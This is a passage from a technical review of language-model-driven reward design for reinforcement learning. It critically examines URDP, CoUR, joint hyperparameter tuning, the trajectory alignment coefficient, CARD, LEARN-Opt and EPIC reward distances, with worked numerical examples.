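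The uncertainty score measures how often a language model writes a component, which has no obvious connection to how much the component's weight affects a robot. For example, a penalty for dropping an object may appear in few samples but still determine whether the robot learns to hold on to it.

The argument seems to mix up two meanings of "uniform". A uniform distribution could mean that the task score is the same for every weight, which is a reason to explore less, or that we don't know which weight is best, which is a reason to explore more. Rarity fits the second meaning better. The language model was probably trained on many programs with reasonable weights for a common component, but its first guess for a rare one is based on less evidence.

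Yang and colleagues' own experiments also count against a flat effect, since removing rare components from finished rewards clearly hurt performance. Removing a component from a weighted sum means setting its weight to zero, so the task score must change considerably somewhere between zero and the tuned weight. The score could still be flat close to the tuned weight, but that weight is unknown before the search.

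The assumption also conflicts with how URDP divides its simulation budget. URDP gives candidates with rare components more tuning steps, explicitly to find good weights for those components, but then discourages the optimiser from moving those weights far. The extra steps may mostly be spent tuning the weights of the common components.

The appendix proves a better error bound for URDP's version of expected improvement, but the proof assumes that someone already knows which weights affect the score. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier result that the error of ordinary expected improvement shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/d}$ after $n$ runs with $d$ weights, apart from logarithmic factors. They show that URDP's version can achieve $n^{-1/m}$ if only $m$ of the weights affect the score. With four weights, reducing the bound to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many runs, but if only two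 matter, it takes 100 times as many. The proof gets this speed-up by setting the penalty to zero for the weights that matter and to infinity for the rest.

### Task scores with equal budgets

In their main comparison of task scores, Yang and colleagues gave every method as many training runs as URDP had needed for its best result. Besides Eureka, they tested Text2Reward, in which a language model writes reward code and can revise it using human feedback.

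| Benchmark | Measure | Human-written | Text2Reward | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac | Human-normalised score | 1.000 | 1.553 | 1.607 | 3.424 |
| Dexterity | Success rate | 0.459 | 0.452 | 0.466 | 0.675 |
| ManiSkill2 | Success rate | 0.434 | 0.554 | 0.449 | 0.792 |

The article states that URDP improved on Eureka by 132%, 45% and 76%. The last two figures match the table, but the table's values for the first, 3.424 for URDP and 1.607 for Eureka, give an improvement of only 113%.

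One task accounts for most of URDP's lead over Eureka on Isaac. On cabinet opening, URDP scored 17.13 and Eureka 4.8. Without that task, the averages are 1.65 and 1.20, a gain of 37%. If each score is capped to between 0 and 3, as Ma and colleagues did in the original Eureka experiments, the gain is 28%. URDP's advantage on the other two benchmarks is spread across more tasks, since they use success rates, which cannot exceed 1.

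URDP scored higher than the human-written rewards on 28 of the 35 tasks, the same on four and lower on three. Its largest shortfall was on grasping and placing an object, where its success rate was 0.77, compared with 0.87 for the human-written reward.

The equal budgets also favour URDP, because each search ends at the point where URDP did best. On the cabinet task, that was after 57 runs, and Eureka reached 17.0 when it was allowed 97. With each method's own budget, the Isaac averages are 3.28 for Eureka and 3.37 for URDP. URDP's higher task scores at a fixed budget are therefore largely the same advantage as its saved training runs.

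### How much the tuning contributes

Yang and colleagues print several rewards before and after tuning. The clearest case is a reward for the Shadow Hand, which turns an object to a target orientation:

$$R=e^{-c\,\alpha}-\alpha+100\cdot\mathbf{1}[\alpha<0.05]$$

where $\alpha$ is the remaining angle in radians. Tuning changed $c$ from 1 to 1.1134, and the human-normalised score rose from 0.929 to 1.165. The optimiser also changed a second constant to 1.1134, but the code never uses it.

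This change in $c$ alters the reward by at most 0.04 per step, while the bonus for reaching the target is 100, so the change seems unlikely to have improved the score by 25%. Differences between training runs are a more likely explanation, especially because URDP keeps the best score from several tuning steps. Training both versions with several fresh seeds would show whether the tuned reward is better.

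In the next round, the language model replaced some components, and tuning then raised the score from 1.583 to 1.882. The optimiser adjusted two constants inside the components but left their weights in the sum at 0.7 and 0.3. The numbers URDP tunes therefore depend partly on which ones the language model presents as adjustable.

For a running humanoid, tuning changed one constant from 10 to 10.44 and another from 0.1 to 0.36, and the score rose from 1.428 to 2.132. This could be a real improvement, but again there is only one reported score for each version.

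The ablations, in which Yang and colleagues replaced parts of URDP, provide broader evidence. They plot results for six tasks, and at equal budgets the complete system did better than each of these versions:

- The language model chose the components and weights together, without a separate tuning stage.
- The language model tuned the weights in a separate stage, with Eureka's prompts.
- Standard Bayesian optimisation tuned the weights, without the uncertainty scores.

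Across the Isaac tasks, URDP matched or exceeded standard Bayesian optimisation with 80% of the training runs. The uncertainty scores may not be the reason it needed fewer runs. The factor $w$ keeps the search near the best weights so far, which could help when there are only a few tuning steps, even if every component had the same score. Yang and colleagues found that fixing $\ell$ at 1 required more training runs, but that test still used a separate score for each component.

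The comparison in URDP only covers language-model tuning with Eureka's prompts, which include less of the search history than a Gaussian process uses. A language model might tune weights better with a different procedure. *ERFSL* (2026), for example, first calculates typical values of the reward components, and the language model uses these to propose five sets of weights that bring the components to a similar scale. After training, the model suggests five adjustments based on a summary of the logs.

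### CoUR: tuning each component separately

CoUR, which Mo introduced in April 2026, also combines uncertainty scores with Bayesian optimisation. A component's uncertainty score is 1 minus the higher of two similarities, in text and in meaning, to other versions that the language model has written. To compare meanings, CoUR uses CodeBERT, a language model for program code.

Mo explains the process using the example of a four-legged robot that should walk at 1 metre per second. The language model writes a reward with terms for speed, stability and smoothness. It then writes several versions of the code for each term, and CoUR calculates the uncertainty score from these versions. If the score is high, CoUR replaces the term with a more consistent version.

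CoUR then tunes the terms one by one. For each term $R_i$, Bayesian optimisation looks for the weights, thresholds and other constants that maximise an objective $J(R_i)$. CoUR gives priority to terms with high uncertainty scores, whereas URDP discourages large changes to their weights. At the end, CoUR adds the tuned terms together:

$$R^*=\sum_i\alpha_i^*R_i^*$$

Tuning each weight separately makes each search much smaller. Mo found that five sampling steps were usually enough, so three terms would take 15 steps. Testing every combination of five values for each of three weights would take 125 runs, although Bayesian optimisation over all three weights together would not need to test them all.

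### When separate tuning fails

Mo describes the terms as interdependent but optimises them independently. This can fail even if each search finds the best value. For example, with a speed weight of 1, the earlier walking robot may learn to stand still if the penalties for its clumsy early gait exceed 0.12 per step.

Suppose the stability and smoothness penalties each start at 0.03 per step for this gait. Raising either one to 0.08 improves the final walk, because the total of 0.11 is still low enough for the robot to learn:

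| | Smoothness penalty 0.03 | Smoothness penalty 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stability penalty 0.03** | Score 0.70 | Score 0.80 |
| **Stability penalty 0.08** | Score 0.80 | Score 0.02 |

Tuning each penalty weight while the other stays at 0.03 gives a weight of 0.08 for both. Together, the penalties then subtract 0.16 per step from the clumsy gait's reward, so the robot stands still and scores 0.02. A search over both weights at once could test this combination and reject it.

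Mo first defines each separate objective $J(R_i)$ as performance on one aspect of the task. But a robot that never moves is perfectly stable and smooth, so the stability and smoothness objectives do not favour walking. In the example, Mo instead describes each objective as a term's contribution to task performance. This would avoid the problem, but a term's contribution depends on the other terms.

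A term's weight also matters only relative to the weights of the other terms. If stability were the only reward, doubling its weight would double every return without changing which policy is best. The weights $\alpha_i^*$ in the final sum therefore have to come from comparing terms. Mo calls them optimised but doesn't describe a joint search for them. CoUR does test the combined reward in simulation, which would show if the robot stands still, but not which weights to change.

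Separate tuning is safe when the terms don't interact. *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026) tunes three parameters in sequence and argues that later choices don't invalidate earlier ones, because each parameter acts on a separate part of the reward. Its experiments vary one parameter at a time, with the other two at their best values, so they can't reveal most interactions. The argument also depends on the structure of that reward, and may not apply to CoUR's example, where speed, stability and smoothness are all affected by the same gait.

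### CoUR's results

Mo reports an average human-normalised score of 5.62 for CoUR on the nine Isaac tasks, compared with 2.78 for Text2Reward and 2.66 for Eureka. On the 20 Dexterity tasks, CoUR succeeded 65.6% of the time, compared with 56.9% for Text2Reward, 55.3% for Eureka and 45.9% for the human-written rewards. Mo scored the final rewards the same way Ma and colleagues did for Eureka.

In the ablations, Bayesian optimisation converged 35% faster on Isaac than tuning by a language model. Compared with optimising the whole reward as a unit, separate tuning improved the Isaac score by 12.4% and success on the Dexterity tasks by 8.7%. So interactions between terms did not cancel out the benefits of separate tuning on average, though they may have on some tasks.

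These results leave most of CoUR's lead on Isaac unexplained. If separate tuning accounts for 12.4%, CoUR would still score about 5.0 without it, nearly twice Eureka's score. Mo reports how many training iterations the uncertainty scores saved, but not how they affected the final score. The article also gives only an average for each benchmark, so one very high score, like URDP's 17.13 on the cabinet task, could account for much of CoUR's 5.62.

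The scores also can't be compared directly with those for URDP, because the same baselines perform very differently in the two articles:

| Method | URDP article, equal budgets | URDP article, each method's own budget | CoUR article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward | 1.55 | 3.28 | 2.78 |
| Eureka | 1.61 | 3.28 | 2.66 |
| URDP | 3.42 | 3.37 | not tested |
| CoUR | not tested | not tested | 5.62 |

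The middle column contains averages of the published scores for individual tasks. For URDP, the same calculation gives 3.37 in both columns, slightly below the 3.42 that Yang and colleagues report for equal budgets.

The simulation budget alone can thus double Eureka's average score, and Mo doesn't state how many training runs each method received. The language model may also matter. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-v3 for all methods, while Mo mentions GPT-4 for Eureka but doesn't name the model behind CoUR. Luck could also explain the difference. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* finds that results in automated reward design vary widely and the average candidate fails, so finding a good one takes several attempts.

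### The best weights depend on the training settings

Both systems tune the reward but leave the training algorithm's hyperparameters unchanged. These include the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the policy, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which determines how much later rewards count. With $\gamma=0.99$, a bonus of 100 for finishing a task in 50 steps' time is worth about 60 now. With $\gamma=0.9$, it is worth about 0.5. A penalty that is small compared with the bonus at $\gamma=0.99$ can therefore outweigh it at $\gamma=0.9$.

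Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, measured this dependence on LunarLander, a simple simulated task in which a spacecraft has to land quickly. They varied one reward weight and one PPO setting at a time, testing 100 values of each with ten seeds per combination. Each pair took 100,000 training runs, which is feasible only because the simulation needs so little compute.

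The best weight on distance from the landing site changed greatly with the PPO settings, and the best weight on velocity changed somewhat. The best weight on tilting hardly changed and was mostly close to zero. A designer who changed the PPO settings could therefore keep the tilting weight but would have to retune the distance weight.

Dierkes and colleagues then compared tuning the reward weights, the algorithm's settings, or both. Their optimiser, DEHB, evolves new settings from earlier ones and gives most of the training time to those that do well in short runs. They used it with PPO and with SAC (soft actor-critic), another standard training algorithm. Each search had the same budget, even when it covered more parameters. The scores below are medians, and higher is better:

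| Task and algorithm | No tuning | Reward weights only | Algorithm settings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Wiping a table, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

On Humanoid, tuning both the reward weights and the algorithm's settings was clearly best. On Ant, tuning the weights brought no benefit, and almost all the improvement came from tuning the settings. The more important of the two differed between tasks, and even between algorithms on the same task. On Humanoid with PPO, picking the weights at random while DEHB tuned the settings reached 5,112, more than DEHB achieved by tuning the weights alone.

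A reward function may score badly because the algorithm's settings don't suit it, and a different candidate might score best with other settings. Yang and colleagues used the same settings for every method on a given task, which makes the comparison fair in one sense, but their results don't show whether the ranking would hold under different settings.

Özkaya and Gauger (2026), in *Optimal Reward Shaping*, apply Bayesian optimisation to both parts together, for a simulated car that learns to park between two others. In their experiments, single training runs with standard algorithm settings consistently failed to converge. They also say that if the collision penalty is too low, the car keeps crashing for small gains in progress, and if it is too high, the car stops moving or stays away from the parking space. They conclude that joint tuning is mandatory for this kind of vehicle control,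 which is a strong claim to base on one parking task.

Joint tuning needs more compute than URDP allots to a single candidate. The searches by Dierkes and colleagues used the equivalent of 133 full training runs with PPO and 80 with SAC, while URDP allows at most about ten tuning steps per candidate. Tuning the algorithm's settings for all 16 candidates would therefore take a lot of compute. Tuning them for only the few best candidates would take less.

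Dierkes and colleagues also tested a way to use uncertainty that doesn't depend on a language model's samples. They rated each policy by its average task score minus its standard deviation across episodes, so that the optimiser preferred consistent policies. On Humanoid with SAC, this reduced the standard deviation from 12% of the average score to 1%, while the median score rose from 6,033 to 6,103. However, this standard deviation measures how consistently a trained policy performs, not how much the result would change if training were repeated with another seed.

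### Setting weights without extra training runs

Each tuning step requires a training run, so some methods try to set the weights from data they already have. *MLREF* combines the language model's assessment of each component with the correlation between the component's value and the task score during earlier training. Components whose values rise with the task score, possibly after a delay, receive higher weights. When choosing components, MLREF also gives rarely used ones a bonus to avoid relying only on familiar ones.

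This requires no additional simulation, but correlation can understate how useful a penalty is. When a robot learns to run, its joints move faster, so a penalty on joint velocity grows as the task score improves. The correlation is then negative, even if the penalty keeps the gait under control. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with the four-legged robot Anymal, removing this kind of penalty lowered the score.

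If a good reward function is already available, another option is to adjust a candidate's weights until the two rewards agree on recorded behaviour. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* reports that this produced an almost perfect correlation with a successful reward for nearly all the rewards its language model wrote, including those that had trained poor policies. But agents retrained with the adjusted weights did not always perform well.

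## Gran Turismo and CARD: checking candidates against ranked trajectories

A designer can also use recorded behaviour to test a candidate when there is no good reward function to compare it with. Someone only has to decide which of two recordings is better. If the candidate gives the better one a lower return, either the candidate or the judgement is wrong. The calculation is quick and needs no new policy, so the designer can check every candidate before choosing which to use for training.

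### The trajectory alignment coefficient

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one attempt at a task. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned such comparisons into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. When there are no ties, it is

$$\sigma=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that the candidate puts in the same order as the person, and $D$ is the number it puts in the opposite order. A perfect match gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and random orders average 0.

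Suppose there are four recordings of the walking robot, of equal length, and three candidates. Candidate A is the earlier three-term reward, with penalties that are too heavy for a clumsy gait. Candidate B penalizes tilt less but penalizes fast joint movement heavily. Candidate C rewards only the robot's forward speed. The table shows each candidate's average reward per step.

| Recording, from best to worst | A | B | C |
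|---|---|---|---|
| Steady walk at 1 m/s | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Slow walk at 0.5 m/s | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Clumsy gait at 0.3 m/s | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Standing still | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| **Coefficient** | **0.67** | **0.67** | **1.00** |

Four recordings make six pairs. A and B each order five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so both have a coefficient of $(5-1)/6=0.67$. The coefficient counts their mistakes equally, but the consequences differ. A ranks standing still above the clumsy gait, so the robot may never start walking, and its task score would then be 0.02. B ranks the slow walk above the steady one, so the robot will probably walk too slowly, but even at 0.5 m/s it scores 0.37.

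Ties complicate the formula. The simple version, which divides by the number of all pairs, is a statistic called Kendall's tau-a. Muslimani and colleagues use tau-b, which adjusts for ties:

$$\sigma=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_r)(C+D+T_h)}}$$

Here $T_r$ is the number of pairs tied only under the candidate and $T_h$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The choice between tau-a and tau-b matters for sparse rewards. A reward that pays 1 for the steady walk and 0 for everything else gets three pairs right and ties the other three. It scores below A under tau-a (0.5) but above A under tau-b (0.71).

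### How much six comparisons can show

Four recordings can be ordered in 24 ways. One of these matches the person's ranking exactly, and three others have a single wrong pair. A candidate that orders the recordings at random therefore scores 0.67 or higher one time in six. Among ten such candidates, there is a 35% chance that at least one scores a perfect 1.

Now suppose a designer has to choose between A, with five pairs right, and another candidate with four right and a coefficient of 0.33. The whole difference comes from one pair. For $n$ separate comparisons, of which a candidate gets a fraction $p$ right, the standard error of the coefficient is

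$$2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With six comparisons, the two candidates score $0.67\pm0.30$ and $0.33\pm0.38$. These scores give little reason to discard either, so the designer should train both or collect more comparisons. If the same proportions held over 60 comparisons, the scores would be $0.67\pm0.10$ and $0.33\pm0.12$, and the designer could reasonably discard the second candidate.

Ranking a larger set of recordings quickly produces more pairs, since 12 recordings make 66. But each recording appears in 11 of those pairs, so they contain less information than 66 independent comparisons. For a candidate that orders 12 recordings at random, the coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.22, the same precision that about 20 independent comparisons would give.

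Muslimani and colleagues measured how stable the coefficient is in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water. They used it to rank 54 reward functions on 1,200 recordings, then compared that ranking with those from smaller samples. The average rank correlation was 0.80 with 10 recordings, 0.83 with 12, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. At 0.83, roughly one pair of rewards in twelve switches order. The 54 rewards ranged from good to useless, so a dozen recordings would probably rank a batch of similar candidates less reliably.

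### Two user studies

A study in the same paper tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners saw pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty and picked the one they thought matched an expert's ranking of 12 recordings. They chose the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and the recordings, and 93% when they also saw the coefficients.

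In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with one reward had an average task score between 30 and 52, while agents trained with the other averaged less than 2. The study therefore shows that the coefficient can tell a working reward from a failed one, but provides little evidence on whether it can choose between two that both work. The researchers also generated the ranking from the task score, so it was free of human error.

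*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, harder test. Another eleven practitioners set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, the simulated spacecraft, without training any policies. One of the researchers had watched pairs of video clips and marked the better landing in each. All participants could see which clip in each pair scored higher under their weights, but only six also saw the coefficient.

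Policies trained on these six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five participants and 100% for the default reward. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were small. The second group's 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one participant's reward nearly always worked and the other four almost never did. If one more of those four rewards had worked, the average would have doubled.

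The coefficient didn't save much work either. Participants who saw it changed their weights 44 times on average, and the others 50 times.

### The filter in the Gran Turismo system

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* uses the coefficient to screen candidates automatically. The goal is an agent that wins races in the video game Gran Turismo 7 while driving fairly, and nobody supplies a task score for this. The system runs four rounds, each with these steps:

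1. GPT-4o writes ten candidate reward functions.
2. The filter calculates the coefficient of each candidate from all comparisons so far and keeps the best five.
3. The system trains one policy on each of the five.
4. GPT-4.1, which can process images as well as text, compares the five policies in pairs. This adds ten comparisons to the collection.
5. A person watches the policy that did best in these comparisons and writes feedback for the next round.

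For each comparison, GPT-4.1 receives up to three minutes of driving from both agents, as video and as numerical data from the game. It describes the driving one 15-second clip at a time. A language model then reads all the descriptions and picks the better agent, with no option to call a tie.

A filter is attractive because training takes so much time and hardware. A production-quality agent takes about ten days to train on an A100 GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Runs within the search are a fifth as long, so each should take about two days. The filter discards half of the candidates, which reduces a search from 40 runs to 20.

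The researchers ran ten complete searches and trained agents with the final rewards for longer. They compared the results with GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, whose reward had been refined by experts over a long time. In one variant, GPT-4o wrote only one candidate per round, as in Text2Reward. In another, a language model gave the feedback instead of a human.

| | Full system | One candidate per round | No human feedback |
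|---|---|---|---|
| Searches whose final agent stayed within the limits for collisions and leaving the track | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Searches whose final agent finished higher than GT Sophy on average | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

None of these versions isolates the filter's effect. The one-candidate version has no filter, but it also trains only a fifth as many policies and has no alternatives to choose from. A fair test would have replaced the filter with a random choice of five of the ten candidates.

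Such a test might well have found no difference. The researchers pooled all 400 comparisons from the ten searches, calculated coefficients from random samples of them, and checked how often the candidate with the higher coefficient had also trained the preferred policy. The coefficient was clearly better than guessing only with about 100 comparisons. In the actual searches, the filter had no comparisons to use in the first round, so its choice was arbitrary, and it had 10, 20 and 30 in the next three. The researchers conclude that the filter was unlikely to have helped much.

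Even 100 comparisons may not be enough for new candidates. According to the published formula, the test included comparisons already used to calculate the coefficients. A policy tends to score well under the reward it was trained to maximise, so when it wins a comparison, its own reward is likely to agree with the result and the loser's reward is likely to disagree. This makes the coefficients appear to predict the result. A candidate that has not yet been used to train a policy lacks this advantage, because there are no recordings of its own policy to compare.

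Errors in the comparisons make it harder to tell candidates apart. Ten people who knew the game also judged some of the pairs. GPT-4.1's judgments matched theirs 74% of the time, slightly less than the 79% agreement among the people themselves. With video alone, its agreement with them fell to 63%. If a quarter of all comparisons are wrong, a perfect candidate matches only three quarters of them and scores 0.5, while a random candidate still averages 0. This halves the differences between candidates, so detecting them takes about four times as many comparisons.

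The possible benefit is also limited. If candidate quality follows a normal distribution, the best of five candidates is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. Even a perfect filter that always kept the best of ten would gain only 0.38 standard deviations over writing five candidates and training them all. A useless filter would do no harm, because keeping five of ten at random is equivalent to writing only five.

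### CARD: rewriting a candidate before training

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) use ranked trajectories to decide whether to train a policy with a candidate reward function. Their system, CARD, described in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, works on one reward function at a time. One part writes the code, and another evaluates it and gives feedback for the next version.

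CARD's check, called Trajectory Preference Evaluation, uses attempts from earlier training and ranks the successful ones above the failed ones, so no person or vision model has to rank the recordings. If a new version of the reward gives the successful attempt a higher return in at least 80% of the success-failure pairs, CARD trains a policy on it. Otherwise, CARD tells the language model about the failure, and the model rewrites the code without a training run. For example, three successful and five failed attempts make 15 pairs, and the reward would have to order at least 12 of them correctly.

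In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm should lift a cube, but a failed attempt receives a higher return than a successful one. This can easily happen if success ends the episode. Suppose a reward function gives 0.5 per step for holding the gripper next to the cube and a bonus of 20 for lifting it. An arm that lifts the cube after 50 steps receives a return of 45, while one that stays next to it for 200 steps receives 100. Training would favour the second behaviour, so CARD is right to reject the reward function.

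The filter in the Gran Turismo system would miss this mistake because it compares average reward per step, to allow for recordings of different lengths. The successful attempt averages 0.9 per step and the failed one 0.5, so the ranking looks correct. Averaging suits a long race, but in a task that ends with success, it can hide that the reward function favors stalling.

CARD can skip training only from the second revision onwards, because it needs recordings from earlier runs, including at least one success and one failure. It therefore can't check candidates on a hard task where every attempt has failed so far, even though bad candidates waste the most training time on such tasks.

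It is unclear how much simulation CARD saves. Sun and colleagues report how many hours a training run takes and how much text the language model processes, but not how many runs the check avoided. The saving would also depend on how many of the rejected versions would have trained a good policy.

### LEARN-Opt: ranking policies without a task score

CARD gets its success and failure labels from the simulator. LEARN-Opt, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, has to derive its measure of success from a written description of the robot and its goal.

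Before the search, LEARN-Opt uses a language model to create three analysers. For each one, the model reasons about what good performance looks like, proposes a measurement and writes code that calculates it from recorded states and actions. For a robot that should run, the measurement might be average forward speed. The model then writes a second function that ranks the candidates by their results. In each round, LEARN-Opt trains a policy on every candidate and records its behaviour. Each analyser votes for one candidate, and the language model revises the majority choice next.

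LEARN-Opt therefore replaces a missing task score but doesn't save any training runs. In a separate test on 150 sets of candidates, the researchers checked how often the vote picked the same winner as a hand-written score. Accuracy improved as the number of analysers rose to three, then changed little, and it fell when each analyser used more measurements.

The researchers ran ten complete searches on each of five tasks and retrained each final reward with four new random seeds. They also tested a version that used a hand-written task score instead of the analysers' votes.

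| Task and measure | Standard reward | LEARN-Opt, best of ten searches | LEARN-Opt, average search | Average search with a hand-written score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 8.07 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 5.42 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet, share of time with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
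| Cartpole, squared angle error (lower is better) | 0.0048 | 0.0034 | 0.0056 | 0.0069 |

The best search beat the standard reward on four tasks, but the average search was worse on all five. The researchers identified the best search using the hand-written task scores that LEARN-Opt is supposed to make unnecessary. A user without such a score would need another way to choose among the ten searches, perhaps letting the analysers vote again or watching the robots. The best result is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same four seeds to select it and to measure it.

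Some of the variation between searches comes from the analysers. The hand-written score reduced the standard deviation across searches from 2.50 to 0.41 on Ant and from 0.49 to 0.09 on the quadcopter. On Humanoid and the cabinet task, this better score hardly changed the average, so candidate quality was probably the limit there.

Another problem is that all training during the search used the same random seed. Policies trained with the final rewards for opening the cabinet kept the drawer open 36% of the time on average with that seed, but only 15% with new ones. LEARN-Opt had partly selected rewards that happened to work with one seed. The researchers point out that this doesn't matter to a user who only wants the trained policy, not a reusable reward function.

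### When a useful reward fails the test

A ranking of recordings can count against a reward that would train a good policy. Suppose a robot should reach a marker, and it gets 1 point for arriving plus 1 point for every metre it gets closer. In one recording, the robot starts 2 metres away and reaches the marker, scoring 3. In another, it starts 10 metres away and gets 6 metres closer before the recording ends, scoring 6. A person would prefer the first recording because the robot reached the marker, but the second has the higher score.

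The reward for getting closer is shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, apart from a small correction for discounting. Muslimani and colleagues prove that such shaping never affects the coefficient if the recordings are infinitely long and both recordings in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. The starting distances differ in the example, so this result doesn't apply. Shaping can also affect the coefficient when clips are short, even if their starts are identical, because it then also depends on where each clip ends.

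A reward can also misorder bad recordings while ranking good ones correctly. Suppose 2 of 12 recordings show good walks and the other 10 show different ways of falling over. A reward that puts the two walks in the right order above all the falls, but orders the falls at random, scores only 0.32 on average. If no robot ever has to choose between those ways of falling, the mistakes are harmless. Yet candidate A's only mistake was also between two poor recordings, and it could stop the robot from ever walking. The coefficient alone doesn't show which mistakes are harmless.

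The opposite error is just as easy to make. A reward that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure passes CARD's check perfectly, even if it is too sparse to learn from, because the check tests whether the reward favours the right result but not whether a training algorithm can learn to produce it.

### When a policy leaves the recordings behind

Candidate C had a perfect coefficient only because none of the four recordings shows a robot moving faster than 1 m/s. Training on C pushes the robot to go as fast as it can. If it reaches 2 m/s, its task score is 0.02, the same as for standing still. Training on C could therefore produce a policy as bad as the one A might produce.

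One recording at 2 m/s would reveal the problem, while more recordings of slow robots would only narrow the error bar. If the person ranks the new recording last, C gets all four new pairs wrong, and its coefficient drops to $(6-4)/10=0.2$. A and B would probably penalise the faster robot's jerky movements enough to rank it last too, which would raise both their coefficients to 0.8.

This is why Muslimani and colleagues recommend varied recordings, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. But a collection can only include behaviour that some policy has already shown, and training searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which may not be in the collection.

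Agreement on recordings can therefore fail to carry over to training. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* adjusted the weights of two poor rewards using recordings from a single training run. After retraining, one agent improved, while the other gained places but also collided more. When Muslimani and colleagues fitted the Lunar Lander weights directly to the expert's 148 comparisons, the resulting policies landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 100% for the default reward.

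Adding recordings of each newly trained policy, as the Gran Turismo system does, helps catch the same mistake in later candidates, but the first candidate with a new flaw still uses a training run. A designer could shorten that run by recording the robot at intervals and having someone compare the clips. With candidate C, the clips would show the robot passing 1 m/s while its return kept rising, and the designer could then stop the run.

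## EPIC and STARC: measuring how far apart two reward functions are

A distance measures how much two reward functions differ, whereas a ranking of recordings is used to check one candidate at a time against a person's judgement. Neither method requires training a policy. If two candidates would lead to the same behaviour, a designer needs to train a policy on only one of them. If a trusted reward function already exists, a candidate's distance from it may indicate how reliable the candidate is.

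Comparing two reward functions by their text or their values is misleading. Dropping a minus sign hardly changes text similarity, which URDP uses to remove near-copies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out the problem with comparing values in *STARC*. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values but not which policy is best, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for walking are nearly equal but favour opposite policies.

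### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Rescaling is one way to change a reward's values without changing the best policy. Potential-based shaping is another:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before the action $a$, $s'$ is the state after it, and the potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The first step of an episode adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return, the second adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on. Each positive term cancels the next negative one, so an endless episode gains only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the robot starts but not on what it does. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that any other kind of added reward would change the best policy for some combination of reward and environment.

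Suppose a robot can be lying, standing or walking, and earns 1 whenever a step ends with it walking. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and give the three states potentials of 0, 1 and 2. Each cell shows the original reward followed by the shaped one:

| From | To lying | To standing | To walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.9 | 1 / 2.8 |
| Standing | 0 / −1 | 0 / −0.1 | 1 / 1.8 |
| Walking | 0 / −2 | 0 / −1.1 | 1 / 0.8 |

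A robot that starts lying down, stands up and then walks forever has a return of 9 under both rewards. If it stands up and stays there, its return is 0 under both. The shaped reward adds 0.9 for standing up and subtracts 0.1 at each later step. After discounting, those subtractions total 0.9 and cancel the initial gain.

The shaped reward still makes learning easier, because it favours standing up before the robot has ever walked.

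### EPIC step by step

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), a distance that ignores both shaping and scale. The first stage converts each reward to a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')]-\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, independently of each other. To see why this removes shaping, let $\bar\Phi$ be the average potential and follow what shaping adds to each term:

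1. The reward itself gains $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$.
2. The average reward for leaving $s'$ gains $\gamma\bar\Phi-\Phi(s')$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding it cancels $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and leaves $\gamma^2\bar\Phi$.
3. The average reward for leaving $s$ gains $\gamma\bar\Phi-\Phi(s)$. Subtracting it cancels $-\Phi(s)$ and leaves $-\gamma\bar\Phi$.
4. The overall average gains $\gamma\bar\Phi-\bar\Phi$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ and subtracting it cancels everything that is left.

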